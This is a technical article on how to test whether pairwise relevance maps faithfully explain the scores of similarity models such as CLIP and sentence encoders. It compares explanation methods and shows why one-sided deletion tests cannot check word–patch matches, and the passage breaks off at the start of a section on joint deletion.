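# Evaluating the faithfulness of pairwise explanations for similarity models

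## Similarity models and pairwise relevance maps

A similarity model is a machine-learning model that takes two inputs, turns each into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding), and returns a score for how alike the vectors are. Search engines use such models to find documents that match a query, and other systems use them to identify faces or pair pictures with captions. The score does not show which features of the inputs produced it. Two chest X-rays may score as similar because both show the same disease or because both have the same printed label in a corner.

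A pairwise explanation, also called a second-order explanation, is meant to explain why a similarity model gave two inputs the score it did. It splits the score over pairs of parts, one from each input. For two sentences, each pair of words gets a number, and for two images, each pair of patches does. Researchers have at least seven ways to compute these numbers, and the results differ. Nobody can read the correct numbers off a network with millions of weights. Testing the faithfulness of a pairwise explanation means finding out by experiment how well its numbers reflect what the model does.

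### The similarity score

In its simplest form the score is

$$y(x, x') = g(x)\cdot h(x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, $g$ and $h$ are the neural networks that encode them, and the dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. When both inputs are of the same kind, one encoder usually serves for both, so that $g = h$. Such a model is a Siamese network, and Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, treat it as the standard case for comparing texts. Inputs of different kinds need two encoders. The best-known example is CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that maps images and captions into one shared space.

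The encoders work independently of each other. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* that this lets a search system compute and store the vectors of all its documents in advance. Independence also constrains any explanation, because the two inputs are combined only in the final product and every term of the score therefore multiplies something from $x$ by something from $x'$.

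Many models, CLIP among them, use the cosine instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(g(x), h(x')) = \frac{g(x)\cdot h(x')}{\|g(x)\|\,\|h(x')\|}$$

Opitz and colleagues note that the two versions correlate strongly in practice. The division is more of a problem for explanations, as a small example will show.

### Why the score splits over pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from an encoder that only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. The score is then

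$$y(x,x') = \langle Wx, Wx'\rangle = \sum_{i,j} \langle W_i, W_j\rangle\, x_i\, x'_j$$

where $W_i$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to feature $i$. Each term contains one feature of $x$ and one feature of $x'$. No term belongs to a single feature, and the terms add up to the score exactly.

For example, suppose a caption has two words that matter, "dog" and "ball", and an image has two regions, one with the dog and one with the ball. A linear encoder turns "dog" into the vector (2, 0) and "ball" into (0, 1). It turns the dog region into (6, 0) and the ball region into (2, 1). Adding the parts gives (2, 1) for the caption and (8, 1) for the image, and the dot product of these sums is the score, 17. The dot products between individual words and regions split that score as follows.

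| | dog region | ball region | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| "ball" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The four inner cells are a pairwise map, with one relevance value for each pair of parts. The totals at the edge are first-order maps, which give one relevance value to each part of an input. Adding the inner cells along each row and column gives these totals, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) states the same relation for second-order attributions in general. The inner cells cannot be recovered from the totals. For example, a map with 11 and 5 in the first row and 1 and 0 in the second has the same totals, but it links "ball" to the dog and not to the ball. A first-order method applied to a similarity model holds one input fixed and spreads the score over the other, so it returns only such totals and cannot distinguish the two maps.

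Deleting the word "ball" from the caption lowers the dot product from 17 to 16, as expected from the table, but raises the cosine from 0.94 to 0.99, because the caption's vector loses the component that pointed away from the image. Dividing every cell by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives a map that adds up to the cosine, but only while those lengths stay the same. Deleting part of an input changes the length of its vector, which depends on how the input's parts combine. A cosine model therefore has effects that no word–region pair accounts for.

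A second complication is that real encoders for text, and now for images, are usually transformers, which mix information between words or patches at every layer. The final vector is therefore no longer a sum of one contribution per part. The score is still a product of two vectors, but an explanation method needs a rule for how much of each vector to credit to each part, and these rules differ between methods.

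### What a pairwise map looks like

For two sentences, the map is a table with the tokens (words or pieces of words) of one sentence down the side and those of the other along the top. Moeller and colleagues show one for the captions "A hot dog sitting on a table covered in confetti" and "Surrounded by glitter, there is a sausage in a bun". The captions share almost no content words, so a high score must come from matches in meaning, and a reader would look for high values between "hot dog" and "sausage" and between "confetti" and "glitter". Cells can be negative for pairs that lower the score. One way to read the table is to select a phrase in the first sentence, add up its rows and colour each token of the second sentence by its total.

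For two images, the parts are square patches. A common version of CLIP cuts each image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, which gives more than 38,000 patch pairs, far too many to print as a table. One solution is again to select a region in one image and colour the other. Another is to draw the images side by side and connect matched patches with lines, using heavier lines for stronger matches. These drawings leave out cells close to zero, so the reader sees only part of the map.

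Eberle and colleagues drew such lines for pairs of photographs compared by VGG-16, an image-classification network. In one pair, the lines connected the eyes of two different birds. In another, where the user would expect two large animals to match, the lines ran instead to a small white calf at the right of the first picture. For a caption and an image, the map links words to image patches.

### How the methods compute the entries

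Two of the methods come from Eberle and colleagues. Hessian × Product, which they use as a baseline, multiplies the two feature values by the second derivative of the score, a measure of how strongly the model reacts to both features changing together:

$$R_{ij} = x_i\, x'_j\, \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_j}$$

Their main proposal, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a first-order method that passes an output value backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it at each step among the neurons that produced it. BiLRP runs LRP once for every dimension $m$ of the embedding, on each input, and combines the results:

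$$R = \sum_{m} \mathrm{LRP}(g_m, x)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(g_m, x')$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the outer product, which multiplies every value in the first map by every value in the second. The parameter $\gamma$ favours positive contributions, and with $\gamma = 0$ BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product. The number of runs grows with the size of the embedding, so Eberle and colleagues first projected the VGG-16 embedding to 100 dimensions.

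Integrated Jacobians, the method of Moeller and colleagues, replaces the derivative at one point by an average. It moves in a straight line from an uninformative reference (a black image, a row of padding tokens) to the actual input and averages each encoder's derivatives along the way. With $r$ and $r'$ for the references and $J$ and $J'$ for the averaged derivatives, the entries are

$$A_{ij} = (x - r)_i \Big(\sum_k J_{ki}\, J'_{kj}\Big) (x' - r')_j$$

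The map's entries add up to the similarity score only approximately, and only if the references score near zero with every input. Moeller and colleagues usually apply the formula to a late hidden layer rather than the raw input. By that layer, the network has already combined information from neighbouring positions, so they concede that an entry for a word's position does not strictly describe that word alone.

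Interaction-CAM is the cheap relative of this method. It uses a single step and references of zero, which leaves

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k a_i\, \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial b_j}\, b_j$$

for hidden representations $a$ and $b$. The expression has the same form as Hessian × Product, moved from the input to a hidden layer.

The image-text similarity map (ITSM) needs no derivatives. It passes the embedding $t_i$ of each token and $p_j$ of each patch through CLIP's final projection and takes their dot product: $R_{ij} = t_i\cdot p_j$. This takes very little compute, but it leaves out how the model combines patches into the single vector it compares. Opitz and colleagues warn that any alignment of last-layer embeddings can be misleading, because those embeddings no longer correspond to the input token at their position.

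The remaining two methods treat the model as a black box and fit a simpler function to its behaviour. InteractionLIME switches random words and patches off, records the scores, and fits

$$\hat{y} = z^{\top} W z' + c$$

where $z$ and $z'$ hold a one for each part that is present and a zero for each that is absent. The fitted matrix $W$ is the map. FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, also fits masked scores. Write $v(S)$ for the model's score when only the parts in a set $S$ remain, with some neutral filler (the mask value) in place of the rest. FIxLIP looks for the numbers $e$ that best reproduce it:

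$$v(S) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i\in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} e_{ij}$$

The sets $S$ contain words and patches together, so the fit includes terms for single parts and for pairs within one input, which the other six methods lack. These terms can absorb the side effects of the cosine. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which come from cooperative game theory, are versions of the fit that weight the sets differently. In the Banzhaf version, a parameter $p$ sets the probability of keeping each part. At 0.5 all sets count equally, and higher values give more weight to nearly intact inputs.

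Integrated Jacobians appears in the FIxLIP paper as XCLIP. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) extends existing first-order maps for CLIP to word–patch pairs.

These formulas estimate different quantities. A derivative describes the reaction to small changes, an average along a path depends on where the path starts, and a fitted function depends on which masked inputs were used to fit it. The central point of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of first-order methods, is that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Pairwise methods build on the same ingredients, and nothing suggests that they avoid this problem.

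### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because the more convincing ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

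The distinction matters in practice because people use pairwise maps to look for shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's vectors separated COVID-19 X-rays from others with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The maps for pairs of COVID-positive scans linked text-like annotations that appeared in both images. On the part of the data that came from many sources, the classifier labeled 40% of the negative scans as positive.

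The same group found that ordinary CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while the maps for two other image encoders, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, highlighted the truck itself. Evidence from outside the maps shows that they had picked out the model with the problem. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier on CLIP's vectors fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. It fell by 0.3 points with SimCLR and did not change with BarlowTwins. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought the accuracy on the logo images back to 85.0%. The claim that the white calf explains the score has no such support beyond the map itself.

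In a more recent example from Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest link in CLIP's map is between the word piece "doll" in the caption and an image patch that shows the word "dollar".

If a pairwise map draws neat lines from truck to truck while the encoder relies on the logo, the user sees what they hoped to see and deploys the encoder. If it draws a line to a logo that the encoder ignores, the user spends effort on a fault that does not exist. Both errors have occurred with first-order maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers trained to depend on a planted signal (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) with classifiers shown not to depend on it. Some first-order maps highlighted the signal even in models that did not use it. In a study with 200 people,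 participants who had not been told about possible planted signals failed to detect the dependence with any of the explanations they were given. The study tested classifiers, and pairwise maps give more detail than first-order ones, but a user who does not know what to look for has the same problem with either, and the extra detail can make a wrong map more persuasive.

Moeller and colleagues write that their pairwise maps are not guaranteed to be robust or faithful, and Opitz and colleagues extend this caution to every method in their survey. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results change with the task and the model. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers would probably never find a perfectly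 faithful explanation, and they asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

Some uses of the maps make the two qualities even easier to confuse. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians on CLIP to predict where people look while they listen to a sentence. Agreement with people is the goal there, but it is not evidence that the map is faithful to CLIP, since a map could resemble human attention better than CLIP does.

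### What a map may be taken to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter to the model, and such claims can be tested. A pairwise map supports three of them, and the invented caption with the dog and the ball shows how one can be true while another is false.

The first claim is about which parts matter. In the correct map, "dog" totals 16 and "ball" totals 1. The altered map with cells 11, 5, 1 and 0 has the same totals, so it is just as good on this claim.

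The second claim is about which parts the model matches with each other. The altered map gets this claim wrong because it links "ball" to the dog region and assigns no relevance to the true match.

The third claim is about how much each match adds to the score. A map with 7 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 3 in the second also adds up to 17, and it puts the four pairs in the correct order, so it is enough for someone who only wants to know the strongest matches. But it shows 7 points for the match between "dog" and the dog region, which contributes 12 in the model, and 2 points for "ball" and the dog region, which contribute none. Anyone who wants to know how far the score would drop without a certain match, for instance without the logo, needs this claim to hold.

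A method can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another. Deleting words or patches and measuring the change in the score mostly tests the first claim. Matches marked by people provide some evidence on the second, but they show what people would match, not what the model does. Testing the third requires measuring how much individual pairs contribute.

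## Why deletion tests for one input fall short when a model compares two

Most faithfulness tests remove the parts of an input that a map marks as important and check whether the model's output changes more than when they remove other parts. Researchers developed this test for models with a single input, mostly classifiers, and later applied it to similarity models by masking parts of one input and leaving the other whole. This can show which parts of an input matter, but it can't show which parts of the two inputs the model matches with each other, and pairwise maps are meant to show those matches.

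### The test for a single input

The best-known removal test is pixel flipping. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, presents it as a loop that runs from the most relevant part to the least relevant:

1. Compute a first-order map for the input and rank the parts by relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant part with a mask value, for example black pixels.
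3. Run the model on the changed input and record the output.
4. Mask the next part in the ranking as well, record the output again, and continue until no parts remain.
5. Plot the outputs against the number of masked parts and take the area under the curve.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) writes the curve as the sequence

$$f(x_{\{i_1,\ldots,i_k\}}), \quad k = 1,\ldots,d$$

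where $f$ is the model, $i_1$ is the most relevant part, $i_2$ the next, and $x_{\{i_1,\ldots,i_k\}}$ is the input after the first $k$ parts have given way to a placeholder. If the ranking is good, the output collapses early and the area is small.

Suppose a classifier assigns the label "bird" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph with three parts, the bird's head, its body and the sky. Masking the head lowers the probability to 0.3, masking the body as well lowers it to 0.1, and masking everything lowers it to 0. The average over the three steps, 0.13, serves as the deletion area. A map that ranks the sky first and the head second might produce 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.37. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) report that integrated gradients, the first-order counterpart of integrated Jacobians, reached a deletion area of 0.27 on a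 photograph of an albatross. They interpret this to mean that the classifier no longer recognizes the albatross at all once about 27% of the pixels are removed.

*RISE* (2018) paired deletion with a second test, insertion, which starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the real pixels in order of relevance. A faster rise in the class probability gives a larger area under the curve, which is a better score. Deletion tests whether the model needs the highlighted parts, and insertion tests whether those parts are enough. *RISE* recommended using both to judge explanations without human annotators.

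The procedure has changed little since then. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that answer questions about images, masks tokens in at most 20 groups of roughly equal size, so one curve takes at most 21 runs of the model.

Both tests use the map only to rank parts and, as Hama and colleagues note, ignore the size of the relevance values. A map that gives the bird's head 90% of the relevance and a map that gives it 40% get the same area if they rank the parts in the same order. The area can also hide how a method got its result. In the comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest drop over the first steps and then leveled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a network to make mistakes. The other two methods did not have this problem.

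### One input changes, the other stays whole

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) adapts deletion and insertion to models that compare two images. In its conditional version, the tester masks 224 pixels of one image at each step, in order of relevance, and records the similarity to the other image, which stays intact. The tester then swaps the images' roles and averages the areas under the two similarity curves. The methods in that study produce a separate heatmap for each image, so each image has its own pixel ranking.

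A pairwise map ranks pairs, and nobody can mask a pair in one image. The tester therefore has to collapse the map into one value per part, usually by adding up its rows:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{ij}$$

The row totals rank the parts of one input and the column totals rank the parts of the other. In the invented dog-and-ball example, the caption's totals are 16 for "dog" and 1 for "ball". One-sided deletion on the caption removes "dog" first, which lowers the score from 17 to 1, and then "ball", which lowers it to 0. The drops equal the totals exactly because the encoders in that example are linear and the score is a dot product.

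With FIxLIP the collapse is less straightforward, since its maps contain a value $e_i$ for each single part in addition to the values for pairs. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the matching first-order value is

$$e_i + p\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping a part during the fit. The pairs count only in proportion to the chance that the other part is present. Take one patch with a single-part value of 0 and pair values that add up to 4, and another with a single-part value of 3 and no pairs. With $p = 0.5$ the patches get 2 and 3, and with $p = 0.9$ they get 3.6 and 3, so the order changes. In a one-sided test every part of the partner stays present throughout, which suggests counting the pairs that involve the partner in full. The formula does not do so. The same pairwise map can thus yield different rankings, and different areas, depending on how the tester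 collapses it.

### Two maps that get the same result

Take the smallest possible similarity model, with two features in each input:

$$y = x_1 x'_1 + x_2 x'_2$$

Let all four features equal 1, so that $y = 2$. The model matches only feature 1 with feature 1′ and feature 2 with feature 2′, so a true map has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A wrong map links feature 1 to 2′ and feature 2 to 1′, with 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere.

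| True map | 1′ | 2′ | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

| Wrong map | 1′ | 2′ | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In both maps, every row and column sums to 1. A one-sided test therefore gets the same ranking from either map, here a tie, and produces the same deletion curve (2, 1, 0). The insertion curves are also identical. To tell the maps apart, the tester has to remove parts from both inputs at once, using zero as the mask value. The score each map implies is then the sum of its remaining cells.

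| Parts kept | Model's score | Implied by the true map | Implied by the wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 1′, 2′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1′, 2′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 1′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A one-sided test uses inputs like those in the first three rows, where the wrong map does as well as the true one. In the last two rows, the wrong map implies 0 when the model returns 1, and 1 when the model returns 0.

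The problem grows with the size of the map. A map for 196 image patches and 10 caption tokens has 1,960 cells, but its row and column totals fix only 205 independent numbers, which leaves 1,755 degrees of freedom. For two images of 196 patches each, the map has 38,416 cells and the totals fix 391 independent numbers. Maps with the same totals get identical one-sided curves for any encoder, because the test uses only the map's totals.

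With these simple encoders, fixing $x'$ at (1, 1) reduces the model above to $y = x_1\cdot 1 + x_2\cdot 1$, so the products between the two inputs become weights on the features of one. This function is additive, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Hama and colleagues show that the best order for an additive function is the order of these contributions, which here are the row totals. A first-order map with the right totals therefore reaches the best possible area, and a pairwise map cannot do better. Hama and colleagues also show that for additive functions the curve for a random order lies, on average, exactly on the straight line between the first and last scores. The curve 2, 1, 0 lies on that line, so in this example the true map also scores no better than a random order.

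Real encoders are not additive, because patches and tokens influence each other inside the network, but these effects arise between parts of the same input. Since the partner input never changes, the deletion curve does not reveal which parts of the partner took part in a match.

A similar calculation applies to integrated Jacobians. Adding up its entries over all parts $j$ of the partner gives

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = (x-r)_i \sum_k J_{ki} \sum_j J'_{kj}(x'-r')_j = (x-r)_i \sum_k J_{ki}\,\big[h_k(x') - h_k(r')\big]$$

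The second step holds because the average derivative along a path, multiplied by the distance travelled, equals the total change in the encoder's output. The right-hand side no longer contains the partner's individual parts. It equals the integrated gradients of the score with the partner $x'$ minus the score with the uninformative reference $r'$. If the reference scores near zero, as the method assumes, the row totals are the ordinary integrated gradients of the similarity score with the partner held fixed. A first-order method could therefore produce the same one-sided result, up to numerical error, without computing any pairwise attributions.

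### Further obstacles

Deleting a word or image region removes every pair that includes it, so a deletion test can't isolate a single pair. If the word "dog" in a caption contributes 12 points to the similarity score with the dog region of the image and 4 with the ball region, deleting the word lowers the score by 16. Any other split that adds up to 16 would produce the same drop. Isolating one pair's contribution requires several scores computed with parts of both inputs masked.

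Entries of opposite sign also cancel in the totals, and such entries are common. Moeller and colleagues studied photographs containing two different objects named in the caption, taken from COCO, a collection of captioned images with boxes drawn around the objects. The relevance between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. Between a word and the other object, it was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after further training on COCO. CLIP thus seems to lower the score for mismatches as well as raise it for matches. A patch with +3 for "ball" and −3 for "dog" has a total of 0, the same as a patch of empty sky. Deleting either patch leaves the score unchanged, as the totals predict, but does not test the two strong entries. Adding up absolute values instead would give the first patch a total of 6 and rank it near the top. Masking it would still leave the curve flat,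 so the test would penalise the map for entries that may be right.

A deletion curve ranks parts and removes them one by one in that order, so each set of removed parts contains the one before. This works when every part has a value of its own, but Baniecki and colleagues point out that it fails once a map contains pairs. Suppose one word adds 1 point by itself, while another word and a patch add 3 points, but only together. The best single part to keep is the first word, but the best two are the other word and the patch, so no single ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

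Redundancy causes a different problem. Sammani and colleagues used conditional occlusion, which slides a 64-by-64-pixel square over one image, blanks out the pixels under it, and records the drop in similarity to the other, intact image. The similarity often stayed high because the context around the square was enough to recognise the match, and in many cases the resulting heatmap marked the background as highly important. Redundancy also affects deletion tests on classifiers, but keeping the second image intact makes it worse because every remaining part of the first image still has its counterpart in the second.

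The last obstacle is that a similarity score has no competing classes. A classifier divides probability among labels, so when the evidence for "bird" disappears, probability moves to other labels and the predicted label eventually changes. Several tests depend on that change. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares six removal tests on text classifiers. One checks whether removing the most important word changes the predicted label, and another measures the share of words that must be removed before it changes. Neither works for a single pair of inputs with a score of 0.3 unless the tester adds a threshold or a list of other candidates.

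Tests that don't need a label change measure how far the output moves, as the area under the curve does. This is an advantage for similarity models in one respect, because a test of this kind was better at telling real explanations from random ones. Chan and colleagues checked how often each of six tests scored the output of an established explanation method higher than random importance scores. For BERT, a transformer for text, the average over three datasets was 77% for a test based on the drop in probability, 68% for the share of words needed to change the label, and 8% for the test of whether removing one word changes the label. But the six tests often contradicted each other. For one film review, the explanation from LIME, a first-order method that fits a simple model to masked inputs, ranked first of four under one test and last under another.

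Deletion tests that measure changes in the raw score are also biased. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that, in theory, no method should beat Value Zeroing on a test that uses raw probabilities, because Value Zeroing already measures how zeroing each word changes the prediction. The paper counts label changes instead, which weakens that advantage. A one-sided test on a similarity model can measure only the raw score, so it tends to favour methods that work by masking.

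The raw score also has no natural zero. Hama and colleagues studied models that predict a quantity, such as the price of a house, and found that the output is usually not close to zero for either the intact input or the fully masked one. The curve between these two outputs can also rise and fall. Similarity scores behave the same way, and as in the caption example, deleting a word can raise a cosine. To account for this, Hama and colleagues measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its end points.

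Some researchers use a classification task instead. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) presents a first-order method for CLIP and runs deletion and insertion tests with CLIP as a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each step, the test records how often the right label ranks first or in the top five. This gives the curve a familiar scale, but it measures classification accuracy rather than the similarity score that the map explains. Suppose masking a patch lowers the similarity to the caption "dog" from 0.30 to 0.20 and the similarity to every other caption from 0.25 to 0.15. The similarity to "dog" falls by a third, but accuracy stays the same because the ranking of "dog" doesn't change.

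Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, studied image encoders trained to pull images of the same class together and push others apart. These encoders have no class output, so they trained a separate linear classifier on top and ran pixel flipping on that. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on ImageNet photographs, the area under the curve was 0.10 for an encoder trained this way and 0.17 for an ordinary classifier. They caution that this gap may not mean the ordinary classifier's explanations are less faithful, since the encoder may instead cope better with masked images, which look unlike anything in training. In either case, the curve tracks a class output that the encoder does not use when it compares two images.

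### Results on image encoders and CLIP

Sammani and colleagues ran their conditional tests in 2022 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and five encoders. The deletion and insertion tests gave different rankings of the methods. One of the encoders was SimCLRv2, an image encoder trained to recognise altered versions of the same picture. On deletion, where a lower area is better, multiplying each pixel by its derivative scored 0.102 on this encoder, while Deep Similarity, which compares each location in one image with the average of the other, scored 0.229. On insertion, where higher is better, Deep Similarity did better, scoring 0.631 against 0.558 for the derivative method.

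The same study shows how a method can score well on a test because it resembles the test. Sammani and colleagues proposed pairwise occlusion, which blanks out regions in both images at once, to solve the problem with redundant context. On one-sided deletion it lost to conditional occlusion with all five encoders, for example by 0.278 to 0.217 on SimCLRv2. They attribute this to flat stretches in the curve, which occur because pairwise occlusion assigns the same value to all pixels in a rectangle. Another reason may be that conditional occlusion and one-sided deletion both measure what happens when one image loses a region and the other stays whole.

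In 2024, Moeller and colleagues adopted the conditional tests for pairwise maps of CLIP. The table gives their results on COCO for a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a large set of captioned web images, and then tuned on COCO. The random row is a control that orders the patches or tokens randomly.

| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
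|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.94 | 113.35 | 4.32 | 9.26 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.43 | 86.48 | 4.05 | 9.89 |
| Random order | 85.04 | 85.18 | 7.52 | 7.47 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 88.88 | 87.53 | 7.41 | 6.72 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.39 | 80.21 | 7.86 | 7.77 |
| ITSM, output layer | 101.35 | 69.01 | 6.28 | 7.82 |

On images, integrated Jacobians has a deletion area 22% below that of random order. InteractionLIME barely beats random order, and the other three methods do worse than random on deletion. On text, InteractionLIME is slightly ahead of integrated Jacobians. Moeller and colleagues suspect that the number of parts in the input explains the difference between images and text. InteractionLIME fits its map to 1,000 randomly masked inputs, a sample that is much more adequate for a caption of about 10 tokens than for an image of about 200 patches.

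The image results are similar for the original OpenAI model. Integrated Jacobians reaches a deletion area of 16.33, compared with 20.47 for random order, and the same three methods are again worse than random. On text, InteractionLIME no longer leads, with a deletion area of 1.07 against 1.06 for integrated Jacobians. The areas cannot be compared between the two models because they depend on how high each model's scores run, and Moeller and colleagues do not rescale them.

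The deletion test ranks patches by their totals over the caption, and for integrated Jacobians those totals are essentially the integrated gradients of the score. The steep decline under integrated Jacobians therefore shows that integrated gradients ranks patches well when the caption stays fixed. Moeller and colleagues take it as a sign that integrated Jacobians can identify the most relevant interactions, but any other map with the same totals would produce the same decline, even one that assigned every patch to the wrong word.

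Random order beats the output-layer version of ITSM by a wide margin at ranking patches, which is good evidence that its patch totals are wrong. The map could still be right about which word each patch goes with. If all of a patch's scores were off by the same factor, too high for some patches and too low for others, the totals would be wrong but each patch's strongest word would stay the same. The same method beats random order on text deletion, 6.28 against 7.52, so a single map can do well on one input and badly on the other.

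### When the partner drops out of the measurement

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, extended BiLRP to transformers and tested it on pairs of sentences. They collapse the map in the usual way, by summing each token's relevance over the other sentence. They then start from a sentence of only mask tokens and restore the real tokens in steps of 4%, most relevant first. At each step they measure the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the partly restored sentence and the complete one. A good ranking reduces this distance quickly, so a smaller area under the distance curve is better. They repeat the procedure for the second sentence of each pair and average over the pairs.

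The table shows the areas for 1,379 pairs from the STS benchmark, a standard set of English sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The embedding method takes dot products between individual token embeddings. SBERT and SGPT are trained specifically for sentence similarity, and mBERT is a multilingual BERT.

| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
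| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| mBERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP has the smallest area for every model, and Vasileiou and Eberle found all the differences statistically significant. It also had the smallest area for every model on 100 pairs of biomedical sentences. Its advantage over random order ranges from 24% for BERT to 7% for SGPT, and the other two methods hardly differ from random order.

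The test, however, measures the distance between two versions of the same sentence. The partner sentence influences the map, and so the order in which tokens are added back, but the test never uses the similarity score. A ranking that ignored the partner and put the tokens with the greatest influence on the sentence's own embedding first could do better on this test than a correct explanation of the score.

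Suppose the caption with "dog" at (2, 0) and "ball" at (0, 1) is compared with an image that shows only a ball and has the vector (0, 5). The score is 5, all of it from "ball", so a correct map ranks "ball" first. The empty caption is 2.24 away from the full caption at (2, 1). Restoring "ball" first reduces the distance to 2, while restoring "dog" first reduces it to 1. The test therefore gives a better result to the ranking that starts with "dog", which contributes nothing to the similarity. For real sentences the two rankings probably overlap, because tokens that dominate an embedding tend to dominate its dot products too. The extent of the overlap is unknown, and the published areas do not separate a token's effect on the embedding from its effect on the similarity.

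Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge that they adapted a test designed for first-order maps, and they used a separate artificial task to check whether BiLRP finds the right interactions.

### What a one-sided test supports

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that every test of faithfulness assumes a particular reading of what an explanation means, and that the tester has to justify that reading for the use at hand. A one-sided test that records the similarity score assumes that a map shows which parts of one input matter, given its partner. An area clearly better than that of a random order supports this reading for a method's totals. But a result for one pair does not carry over to another, because what matters in one input depends on its partner. The caption above needs "dog" when the image shows both objects but not when it shows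 only a ball.

Some users need only a total for each word, such as someone who runs a search engine and wants to know which words of a document brought it up for a query. A first-order map with the query held fixed gives these totals with a fraction of the computation BiLRP needs. BiLRP requires a separate run for each embedding dimension, and for the 768 dimensions of the models Vasileiou and Eberle used, this took around two minutes on their hardware. It makes little sense to do all those runs only to add up the rows.

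Deletion tests on one input are not enough to find shortcuts. In the pair of garbage trucks that CLIP matched by a logo, a tester could mask the logo in one photograph and measure the change in the score. A large drop would confirm that the logo matters in this comparison. But the drop would be just as large if CLIP had matched the logo with lettering elsewhere on the other truck, because the second photograph stays intact in every run.

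## Deleting and inserting parts of both inputs together

A tester who suspects that CLIP matched the two garbage trucks by their logos can mask everything except the logos in both photographs and run the model again. If the similarity score stays high, the logos alone are enough for a match. The tester can then keep the logo in one photograph and some other part of the truck in the second. If the score falls, the match depends on the two logos together.

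Joint deletion needs a rule for choosing which parts to keep, and the two main published tests use different rules. A test from 2021 starts with an object that people have outlined in one image and uses the map to find its counterpart in the other. The test from the FIxLIP paper uses the map alone to choose parts from both inputs, for every possible number of parts.

### An object and its counterpart

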